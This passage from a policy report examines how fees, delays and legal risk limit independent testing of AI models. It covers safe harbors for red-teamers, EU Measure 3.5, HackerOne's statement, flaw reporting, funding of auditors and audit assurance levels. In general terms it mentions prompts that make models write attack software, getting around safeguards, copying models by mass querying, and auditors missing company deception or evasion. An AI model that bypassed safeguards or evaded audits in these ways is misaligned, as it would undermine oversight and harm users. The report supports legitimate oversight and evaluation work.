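The study can't measure how much outside scrutiny such friction prevents, because it included only projects that went ahead and left public documents. It does show that a count of participants can hide how much some depend on others. Kenya is listed as a contributor to two of the joint exercises, but the records don't establish that it could have repeated either test by itself.

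### Who drops out, and which questions go with them?

A higher price first excludes the researchers with the least money, who may ask different questions from the ones who stay. The clearest evidence comes from a case where access improved, when satellite images from NASA's Landsat program became cheaper and easier to share. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) matched about 24,000 publications to almost 3,000 places on Earth and found that better access increased both the quantity and the quality of the research. It also disproportionately helped scientists with fewer resources enter the field, according to the paper's summary, which The Living Library reposted.

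The lower price of Landsat images benefited science generally, and no company was trying to avoid embarrassment in that case. Since a lower price helps poorer researchers most, there is little reason to think a higher one would spare them.

High prices also limit which questions the remaining researchers can answer. If one post in 1,000 is hateful, a random sample of 10 million posts contains about 10,000 hateful ones, enough to measure a 20 percent rise. A sample of 10,000 posts, the monthly limit on X's $100 Basic plan, contains about ten, and a 20 percent rise to twelve could easily be chance. A researcher on that plan can therefore show that hate speech exists on X, but not whether it is getting worse. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of AI models.

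These costs also hinder research on current events. Tim Weninger, an engineering professor at Notre Dame, told Dang that his team was "flying blind" in tracking influence operations linked to China. Researchers can still use old data to study past campaigns, but not to detect new ones.

Whoever controls an AI evaluation tends to choose its questions. Of the three African projects on safety across languages, only the agent test, for which Kenya wrote ten tasks, introduced risks defined from African contexts. Another, the Uhura benchmark, translated existing English tests into six African languages. Its team used free credits from OpenAI, where several of its authors worked.

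Scoring can go wrong for the same reason. In the July 2025 exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and were usually least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. That fits the Kiswahili results, but influence over a test doesn't guarantee good scoring. In the February exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, even though Japan had co-led that part of the work.

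### When is friction worth its cost?

The strongest argument for these obstacles is that open access has caused harm. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook sharply restricted the API through which apps had collected people's data. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone published the whole model online, which Meta could not undo. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied abilities from OpenAI's models by sending them large numbers of automated queries. A company can't know what an applicant intends, so some obstacles may be worth imposing on many honest researchers if they stop one thief.

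*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out this case in more detail. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and rates how much each type of access could contribute to each type of attack. It rates permission to change a model's internals "high" in four categories, including tampering with the model and removing its safeguards. It rates permission to send questions and read the answers "high" in one category, getting around safeguards, and places it among the least risky types overall. The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Still, the researchers had no obvious reason to play down the risks of access, since Google supported their project.

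Two tests help identify useful barriers to access. The burden should rise with the risk a request poses, and not merely exclude people with little money. There should also be no equally effective safeguard that burdens users less.

X's API prices are a poor way to keep out scammers. Musk claimed that scammers were abusing the API (Fortune, 2023), but the company was also looking for revenue, and a former employee told Dang that X ended free academic access because of money. A scammer who expects to make $2,000 a month from the data will pay $100 for it, while a doctoral student who expects to make nothing may not. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's terms, the price is then an ordeal that burdens researchers more than the scammers it was supposed to deter.

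A small fee per account can discourage people from running fake accounts in bulk. At a dollar each, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $10,000, while an honest researcher with one account would pay a dollar. This argument supports a low price per account, but it doesn't justify charging $42,000 a month.

Volume limits on AI models have a better justification, because copying a model takes far more answers than most evaluations do. But a rival company can afford the tokens more easily than a university can, so the fee alone does little to prevent copying. The safeguards Hurel and colleagues recommend include reviewing query patterns, logging sessions and giving evaluators credentials that expire automatically, but not charging higher prices.

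Applied to other kinds of friction, the same tests give mixed results.

| Friction | Does the cost rise with the risk? | Is there a cheaper safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's $500 monthly cap for new customers | Partly, because the company knows little about them | Probably, such as checking who the customer is |
| Approval for models with strong hacking or biology skills | Yes | Not an obvious one, though faster decisions would help |
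| Ireland's seven conditions for platform data | Partly, but a request for TikTok's internal guidelines has to meet all seven | Probably, such as fewer conditions for data that describes no user |
| Virginia's fees for plate-reader logs | They rise with staff time, much of it for protecting drivers | Possibly, if the software kept drivers' details separate from the start |

Charging a fee for access doesn't protect trade secrets, because anyone who pays learns them, unless the fee covers the work of removing them first. A company with real trade secrets needs a rule about what it may withhold and a way for outsiders to challenge its decisions.

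Some safeguards cost outsiders less but the company more. Meta could have let researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own machines, which would have made the leak much less likely, but it would have had to pay for the computing. Instead, it approved each researcher individually, which was cheaper for Meta but didn't prevent the leak.

### Does the amount of published research show that friction is harmless?

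Prices, delays and legal risk have not stopped outside scrutiny of AI. People outside the AI companies publish a great deal about AI models. Kapoor and colleagues ran more than 21,000 agent tests, Artificial Analysis tests each major release, and the UK's AI Security Institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Hurel and colleagues also describe a growing group of specialist evaluators.

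However, the number of published papers can stay high even when researchers have lost much of their access to data. In 2024, the year after X ended free access, researchers published 87 percent as many Twitter studies as the year before, although most academics could no longer collect new data on a useful scale.

The loss also depends on how many teams could run the same test. Suppose 100 teams can run a particular test, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. At least one will almost certainly run it, and if prices, delays and legal risk halve each team's chance, the probability that at least one does is still over 99 percent. If only five teams have the necessary skills, the same halving cuts that probability from 41 percent to 23 percent.

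Common questions about popular models, such as which one writes the best code, probably get answered regardless of fees. The work that doesn't get done is more likely to involve long agent tasks, restricted subjects such as biological weapons, and languages that few evaluators speak. Among the institutes that didn't lead the July 2025 exercise, only those from Kenya and France contributed new tasks. If the Kenyan team had been too busy that summer, probably nobody else would have written the ten tasks it contributed.

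## How would a safe harbor protect testers?

Legal risk may be the easiest barrier for an AI company to remove, since it only has to promise not to punish people who test its models responsibly. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue these testers, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to close or restrict their accounts.

A company that has agreed only not to sue can still stop a study halfway through by closing the account, and one that has agreed only to leave accounts open can still sue once the findings appear. In the earlier rough estimate, the risk of a lawsuit cost a tester about $180 per project and the risk of a ban cost $1,000, so a promise not to sue would remove only about 15 percent of the combined cost. But a freelancer who could survive a ban but not a $100,000 legal bill might still value the promise not to sue more.

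### What did researchers propose in 2024?

Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises in their 2024 paper. Under the legal one, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waive any of its terms that prohibited the research. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

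Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize testers' accounts. It could not restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests. It would also arrange independent reviews of research proposals, hear appeals and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. A guarantee would be stronger but hard to keep, because an automated filter can suspend an account before anyone at the company knows who owns it.

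In return, testers would examine only the systems the company had opened to testing, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would cover traditional security research as well as tests for any behavior that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech.

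The most important condition is that the company can't be the sole judge of whether testers acted in good faith. Protection would depend on what testers did rather than who they were, and in a dispute they would have to justify their actions in court.

Decisions about accounts have to be made sooner than a court could rule, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, nonprofits or a government program approve researchers. Each organization would vouch for its own people and take responsibility for any misuse of its API keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as a go-between for research on Meta's data.

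A company that wanted to keep control could review suspensions afterward instead. In the paper's sketch, testers register in advance, giving their institution, API key, sensitive topics and timetable. If a filter flags an account, the company checks whether it is registered, whether the institution is recognized, whether the prompts fit the plan and whether the tester has broken the disclosure rules. If the company still suspends the account, an impartial reviewer hears the appeal within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

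Registration is practical, but it undermines the idea that conduct matters more than identity. A freelancer with no ties to a recognized institution would fail one of the checks no matter how carefully they worked. Independent researchers also had the most trouble getting permission in the 2017 experiment with electronics and software makers. A 30-day appeal is also slow for someone studying a model whose successor may be released within three months.

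### Where should a tester send a flaw?

Testers protected by a safe harbor still need somewhere to send their findings. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, presents proposals for this problem from a 34-author paper published in 2025. Many companies offer only an email address, so many researchers don't report flaws at all, or tell one developer but not others whose models have the same weakness.

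The paper proposes a standard AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies the flaw violates, and add tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears.

A company that doesn't know how often a failure occurs may dismiss a real flaw. If a prompt causes a failure in 12 of 3,000 attempts (0.4 percent), an engineer who tries it 100 times has a 67 percent chance of never seeing the failure (0.996^100).

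A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive these reports and pass them to everyone affected, including developers, suppliers of training data and sites that host models. This would save testers from having to find out which products use a faulty model, information that often isn't public. The center would need strong security, since its records of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals.

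Longpre and Appel also want companies to let testers report anonymously and to accept reports of flaws in safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Under their version of the legal promise, a company would not take legal action unless it had evidence that the tester had broken its rules, so testers would not have to prove their good intentions.

### What does the EU code promise?

The EU's Code of Practice contains a form of safe harbor that several leading developers have accepted. It appears in Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release, and is separate from Appendix 3.5, which covers the outside evaluations described earlier. The table follows the text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

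| Subject | What a signatory promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators can use the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, and can read both versions' reasoning where it is available | How many evaluators and how much use are adequate |
| Selection | To publish criteria for assessing applications | How strict the criteria may be; they can differ for each kind of access |
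| Use of results | To use evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and not to train models on the tests without permission | How an evaluator could check this |
| Retaliation | To take no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing | Which actions count as technical retaliation, though closing an account presumably does |
| Publication | To delay or block findings for no more than 30 business days after learning of them | When a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary" |

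Free access goes beyond the 2024 safe harbor, under which testers would keep their accounts but still pay for access. Free access would remove $18,400 of the $36,000 cost of the agent test priced earlier. The ban on training also helps, because a company that trained a model on the test questions could raise the model's score without making it safer.

The protection from retaliation lasts as long as evaluators meet five conditions:

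1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They don't deliberately do anything with the access that could seriously endanger the public.
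4. They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing flaws.

The first three conditions depend on intent, so an evaluator who accidentally caused an outage would keep the protection. The fifth gives the company some control because the company writes the procedure, but it normally can't use it to hold back findings for more than 30 business days. That is about six weeks, less than half of the 2024 proposal's usual 90 days. Measure 3.5 allows more time in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the flaw would materially increase the risk.

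#### Whom does Measure 3.5 leave out?

Measure 3.5 protects only the evaluators a company selects, so an ordinary customer who runs the same test gets no protection. It also covers only systemic risks from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. A reporter who tested a small company's hiring tool for bias probably wouldn't be covered. Even a leading developer doesn't have to provide access if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for the risk in question.

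Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 3.5, and DeepSeek isn't on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Companies that don't sign can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines.

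The Code came out in July 2025, but as of early December 2026 no signatory appears to have published its selection criteria. A company may have posted them somewhere obscure, but they are of little use if applicants can't find them. Without the criteria, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a freelancer or a small university group could qualify.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, is still deciding who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. In July 2026 it discussed a scoring system with experts from 19 organizations. The Commission published the workshop report in October with *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but the report gives only the Office's current views. A common standard could save evaluators from having to prove to each company separately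 that they qualify. But if it rewards long experience with advanced models, it will favor groups that companies have already invited.

#### What has the AI Office enforced?

The Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. It can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. So far it has mostly asked questions, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

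The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered "external evaluation," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. That could include Measure 3.5, but there is no public sign that the Office has asked about selection criteria or retaliation. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up such requests with its own evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market if necessary.

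The Office's small staff may limit how much it can check. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

Measure 3.5 itself gives an evaluator no way to appeal if a company breaks its promise. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, which an evaluator could try. Even if the Office took up the complaint, it might not act in time to save the study.

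### What do HackerOne, developers and legislators offer?

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith AI researchers, even for bypassing technical protections, and to exempt their research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". Researchers don't need to be selected by the company to qualify. The statement's definition of AI research includes looking for an "unintended outcome", so it can cover tests for a chatbot's dangerous advice as well as for security holes.

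The statement contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open. A researcher could argue that the company has waived the rule it would use to justify a ban, but OpenAI's terms, for instance, also let it close an account for other reasons. The statement covers research "reported to us while this program is active," so a tester who published first, or who found no flaw and reported nothing, might not qualify.

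HackerOne's guidance for companies would give testers more protection than the statement. It recommends protecting all good-faith research by default and rules out withdrawing the protection retroactively. Under the guidance, a company also shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research, but the guidance doesn't name anyone who could settle the dispute.

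Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor statement, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs. When HackerOne announced the AI statement in January, it named Anthropic among its customers but didn't name any company that had adopted the statement.

Developers' own policies remain narrower. When HackerOne announced its framework, Anthropic's disclosure policy required researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, do no more than necessary to prove it exists, and tell nobody else about it without notice from Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Anthropic supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI ran a network of outside red teamers, but it chose the members and commissioned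 the work, which for some took only 5 to 10 hours a year.

Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for AI safety researchers. Illinois has since taken a different approach with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, as Charnock and colleagues explain. This guarantees some outside examination but doesn't protect testers whom nobody hired.

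### What would happen to one tester?

Suppose a freelancer with an ordinary paid account finds a prompt that makes a model write working attack software in 12 of 3,000 attempts. On the tenth day of testing, the company's filter suspends the account. The freelancer wants to report the flaw, finish the study and publish it.

| Scheme | Can the company sue? | Can it keep the account closed? | When can the tester publish? |
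|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms of service | Yes, for breach of contract | Yes | At any time, at their own risk |
| 2024 proposal | No, if the tester followed the rules | Not if a review finds that the research was in good faith | Usually 90 days after reporting the flaw |
| Measure 3.5, if the company had selected the tester | No, if the tester met the five conditions | No, on the same conditions | Normally no later than 30 business days after reporting |
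| Measure 3.5, if it had not | Yes | Yes | At any time, at their own risk |
| HackerOne's statement, if the company had adopted it | No, if the tester acted in good faith and reported the flaw | Unclear | The statement sets no deadline |

Measure 3.5 offers the best terms, but this freelancer probably can't get them. The 2024 proposal would help more people, although a freelancer who hadn't registered might lose their account during the appeal.

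Reporting becomes riskier for the freelancer if the same prompt works on a second company's model, because the first company's promise doesn't bind the second. Reporting the flaw to the second company would mean admitting to a breach of its terms. Anonymous reporting through a coordination center would let both companies fix the flaw without exposing the freelancer.

### Could criminals hide behind a safe harbor?

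Under a legal safe harbor, a company gives up its claims only against testers who obey the law and the disclosure rules. A criminal who used a model to write attack software could claim to be a researcher, but would usually not be protected. Someone who sold the software or never reported the flaw, for example, would not qualify.

A technical safe harbor is riskier because someone with an open account can do damage before the company finishes checking their explanation. Suppose a company's filters flag 10,000 accounts a month, of which 100 belong to genuine testers. If the company heard every owner's explanation before suspending their account, the owners of the other 9,900 would also keep their access during the review. If testers registered in advance, the company could suspend the unregistered accounts at once and review only the registered ones.

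Criminals might still register under false pretenses. The 2024 proposal makes this harder by having an institution vouch for each researcher, and the company could suspend an account and contact the institution if it remained suspicious. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of more research would outweigh the added misuse, but acknowledge that this trade-off needs more evidence.

### Who else could sue or prosecute?

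A company can only promise not to sue testers itself. A copyright owner whose text appeared in a tester's results could still sue, and so could a customer whose private data leaked during the test. HackerOne warns in its statement that third parties "are not bound" by it. If one of them sues, the company promises only to confirm, at the tester's request, that the research was in good faith.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, goes further for people in its bug bounty program. When a flaw affects another company, GitHub may pass on the substance of the report, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the other company to commit not to sue. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. But a company that refuses to commit may learn of the flaw later.

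A company also cannot waive criminal law. In some places, knowingly prompting a model to produce certain content is a crime whatever the purpose, particularly with models that generate images or video. Hacking, by contrast, is a crime only if the person lacks authorization. If the company declares in advance that a test is authorized, prosecutors will find it much harder to show that the tester lacked authorization.

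Longpre and colleagues want governments to publish clear guidelines for testing illegal content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbors by statute. Prosecutors can also offer some protection without a new law, as the US Justice Department did in its 2022 policy on security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how it applies to AI.

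### Is "good faith" too vague?

HackerOne's definition requires testers to avoid "any harm" and use what they learn "primarily" to promote security or safety. A company could argue that a journalist who exposes its chatbot's racial bias doesn't qualify, because the journalist's main purpose was a story and the story harmed the company's reputation. The journalist might reasonably expect to qualify, since publicity often gets a flaw fixed.

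Measure 3.5 is clearer because most of its conditions describe particular acts, such as misusing user data or making threats. But a list of specific acts can miss new kinds of abuse, and Longpre and colleagues expect definitions of good faith to change as models create new risks. A sensible compromise is to list the forbidden acts, as Measure 3.5 does, and let an independent reviewer decide unusual cases.

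The choice of reviewer probably matters more than the definition. A quick review by an outsider would protect most testers better than a perfect definition that only a court could apply, because testers may run out of money before they win in court.

### Do safe harbors lead to more reports?

Software security gives good reason to expect that a promise not to sue would encourage testers to come forward, but the evidence is indirect. In the 2017 study, many security researchers had avoided targets because of legal concerns, and few companies gave permission for a test. With a standing promise, researchers wouldn't need to ask. But the study's results measure the problem, not how many people would come forward if companies made that promise.

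HackerOne, which runs many disclosure programs and sells them to companies, predicts that its AI safe harbor will bring "higher-quality testing and stronger outcomes". It has a financial interest in that prediction, and neither its announcement nor its guidance includes figures on reports.

Estimating how many extra reports a safe harbor brings in would require comparing programs that adopt one with similar programs that don't. Suppose a program receives 40 valid reports in the year before it adopts a safe harbor and 60 in the year after. If similar programs without one went from 40 to 55, the safe harbor would account for about 5 of the 20 extra reports. That estimate would be too high if the company had also raised its rewards that year.

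In January 2024, OpenAI decided to protect academic research on model safety, while its main rivals protected security research at most. Comparing the number of independent safety tests published on each company's models before and after that date might show whether this protection increased testing, although ChatGPT's growing popularity would also have attracted testers.

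## Which other designs cut cost and delay?

A safe harbor can protect testers from punishment, but they still face fees, delays and paperwork. Other designs reduce these burdens, mostly by having AI companies, taxpayers or donors pay instead. Whoever pays may gain influence over the scrutiny, so the cheapest design for testers isn't always the best.

### Who should pay for testing?

Free credits cover an outsider's model fees but not staff, and the company can withdraw them. A company that hires an auditor pays for the staff too, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency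 could go to another. Investors then relied on ratings that hid the risk of the underlying mortgages.

A field experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the pollution limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the source of the money may explain only part of the result. Rechecking a smokestack reading is also easier than rechecking a judgment about whether a model is deceptive.

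Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for "independent verification organizations", licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. It would work as follows:

1. A law makes companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify.
3. A separately governed administrator invites bids and assigns an evaluator, comparing prices only among bids that meet the technical requirements.
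4. The company can object if the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

The sums look manageable for large developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months could cost $1 million or more. If 15 companies each paid for one a year, the fund would need at least $15 million. A further 10 percent for other testers would raise $1.5 million, enough for about 40 of the $36,000 agent tests priced earlier. The grants in Kalkar and colleagues' proposal would pay for training, shared methods and similar work, but not for reporters to investigate their own questions.

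The fund needs a law requiring companies to pay into it, because voluntary payments depend on their goodwill. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The board members' contracts are with the trust rather than Meta, but the board still depends on Meta to add money. Even a compulsory fund could fail if companies gained influence over its administrator. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organizations that could benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

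The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Applicants would have one place to go, but a group the clearinghouse rejected might lose its funding and credentials together. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers and an industry levy as other possible funding sources, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

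Taxpayer-funded computing helps people who study models that anyone can download. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. But a public computer can't run a closed model without the developer's cooperation, so someone testing GPT-6.2 Astra would still have to pay OpenAI. For closed models, a public grant that testers can spend with any developer would be more useful.

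### What should happen when a decision is late?

A deadline has little effect if the decision-maker loses nothing by missing it. US federal agencies that answer a records request late generally lose the right to charge search fees, but those fees bring in very little. The requester can also sue, but this mostly helps people who have lawyers.

A stronger rule lets the applicant go ahead if nobody answers by a deadline. In the United States, a company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects. A regulator could apply the same rule to some requests for platform data.

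Approving applications by default when a decision is overdue makes sense only if a mistaken approval would do limited harm. Suppose 95 percent of applications are sound and each sound one brings the public one unit of benefit. Approving every overdue application is then worthwhile on average if an unsound one does less than 19 units of harm (0.95 / 0.05). Requests for TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines would probably meet this condition, but requests for users' private messages probably wouldn't. Overdue applications for sensitive data could instead go to a second official with a short deadline.

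Overworked officials might respond by refusing applications just before the deadline. If they give reasons, the applicant can at least contest the refusal, but a hasty refusal may only restart the wait. The drug rule is already used in a field with serious risks, though officials might handle requests for data differently.

Companies can also delay an evaluation by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an arbitrator make a binding decision if the company and the evaluator can't agree on access. If the evidence still doesn't arrive, the evaluator would report that there was too little to reach a conclusion. The company then couldn't pass by withholding evidence, but it would suffer only if regulators or customers treated the missing conclusion as a bad sign.

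Publishing waiting times costs little and helps people plan. Applicants to companies' research programs have had trouble telling a slow approval from a refusal, and a typical decision time would help them judge when to stop waiting. But publishing the figures doesn't add staff. The US government reports its response times every year, and its backlog of records requests still grew in fiscal 2025.

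### Can standard terms and shared tools save effort?

Evaluators and companies could save time by starting from standard terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Conrad Stosz and colleagues. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as "a standard and checklist".

Adan and colleagues summarize the main conditions of AEF-1. Evaluators should at least be able to ask a model whatever they want, and ideally examine its internals. They also need enough computing power to investigate unexpected results, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares.

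SecureBio, a group that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, has adopted AEF-1. SecureBio asks for versions of models without safety filters and states publicly if it got too little access. Developers can point out confidential information for SecureBio to remove from a report, but they can't use this to hide poor results. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs and discloses these payments.

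AEF-1 mainly helps evaluators who have already negotiated access, since it can't make a company invite anyone. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't remove the incentive for evaluators to go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for the Forum's members, acknowledge this pressure.

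Even with a checklist, the two sides still have to write a contract. Charnock and colleagues argue that an agreement for embedded evaluators should settle access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. If a standard contract covered all four, a small university group would need to negotiate only the exceptions. SecureBio's practices show that evaluators can work with AEF-1, but nobody has measured how much time such standards save.

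#### Testing a model without taking it away

Secure remote access could reduce the risk of leaks without requiring every evaluator to come to the company's office. One version uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads the test questions. The computer runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share. This prevents the company from training its model on the questions and the evaluator from copying the model.

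Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026). A company would have to build and maintain the secure system, and tight limits on what leaves it could make unexpected results hard to investigate.

#### Help with applications

Applicants for European platform data could share the work of learning the rules. Researchers had filed 49 applications for non-public data by May 2026. In a hypothetical case where a shared template cut the time each team spent on its security and data protection plans from 100 hours to 40, the teams would save 2,940 hours in total. The template would be worthwhile even if a specialist took 300 hours to write it, but a mistake in it would spread to every application. Copying a plan that a regulator had already accepted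 would be safer, but no application had succeeded by mid-September.

### Can agencies release records more cheaply?

A fee waiver shifts the cost of a records search from the requester to taxpayers. Waiving every fee would cost US federal agencies only about $2.5 million a year, plus the cost of handling any extra requests. A small police department would feel the change more. Culpeper estimated that one request would take 120 hours, which is three weeks of work for one employee, and a waiver wouldn't shorten that. If waivers attracted more requests and the agency didn't hire more staff, everyone would wait longer.

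One compromise is to waive fees only for records about an agency's use of AI and to require the agency to post whatever it releases. The public would then pay for each search only once. Agencies could also buy software that exports its logs without personal details, which would reduce the redaction hours that made Virginia's plate-reader records expensive.

Some information should be public without anyone having to request it. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems an agency uses, usually with each system's purpose and supplier. To fill in an entry, officials have to write down what a system is for, which the agencies Brauneis and Goodman studied had often failed to do.

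Official reviews have found large gaps in these registers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 federal agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their lists of AI uses. In March 2025, the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized a register that was mandatory for departments but had only 33 entries that January. Both lists have grown since, but the number of entries doesn't show how many systems are missing.

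Even with a complete register, people could answer only simple questions. A resident could learn that the police use plate readers, but would still have to request the logs to find out whom officers searched for.

### Could one audit replace many requests?

Suppose 20 groups want to know whether an AI company follows its own safety rules before releasing a model. If each tried to negotiate access to confidential files, most would fail. Under mandatory verification, the law requires the company to show those files to a qualified auditor, who publishes a conclusion that all 20 groups can use. The company explains its systems and arranges protection for its secrets once, instead of repeating this for each group.

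The value of that conclusion depends on how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
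| 2 | Several months | Adds samples of training records, safety documents and wider staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Adds the internals of all models and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

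At the first level, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Many of its contributors work for groups that conduct evaluations, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

An audit gives the public a conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to correct a problem. Businesses that use the AI system would get the findings relevant to their own use. The public would get only a short statement on each evaluation, covering what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits, and a separate set of anonymous findings combined from many evaluations, so a researcher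 who doubted a result couldn't check the underlying files.

The legal duty also has to cover suppliers. When Michigan's state auditors asked for data on an algorithm that the unemployment agency used, the agency relied on an outside company to supply it. Kalkar and colleagues say the company failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which held back later audits.

#### What have governments and companies agreed to?

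CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Kalkar and colleagues describe five state laws on verification organizations or AI auditors, and only the Illinois law requires companies to undergo audits. Those audits begin in 2028 and cover catastrophic risks, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. California will officially recognize verification organizations that meet its standards, but companies don't have to use one.

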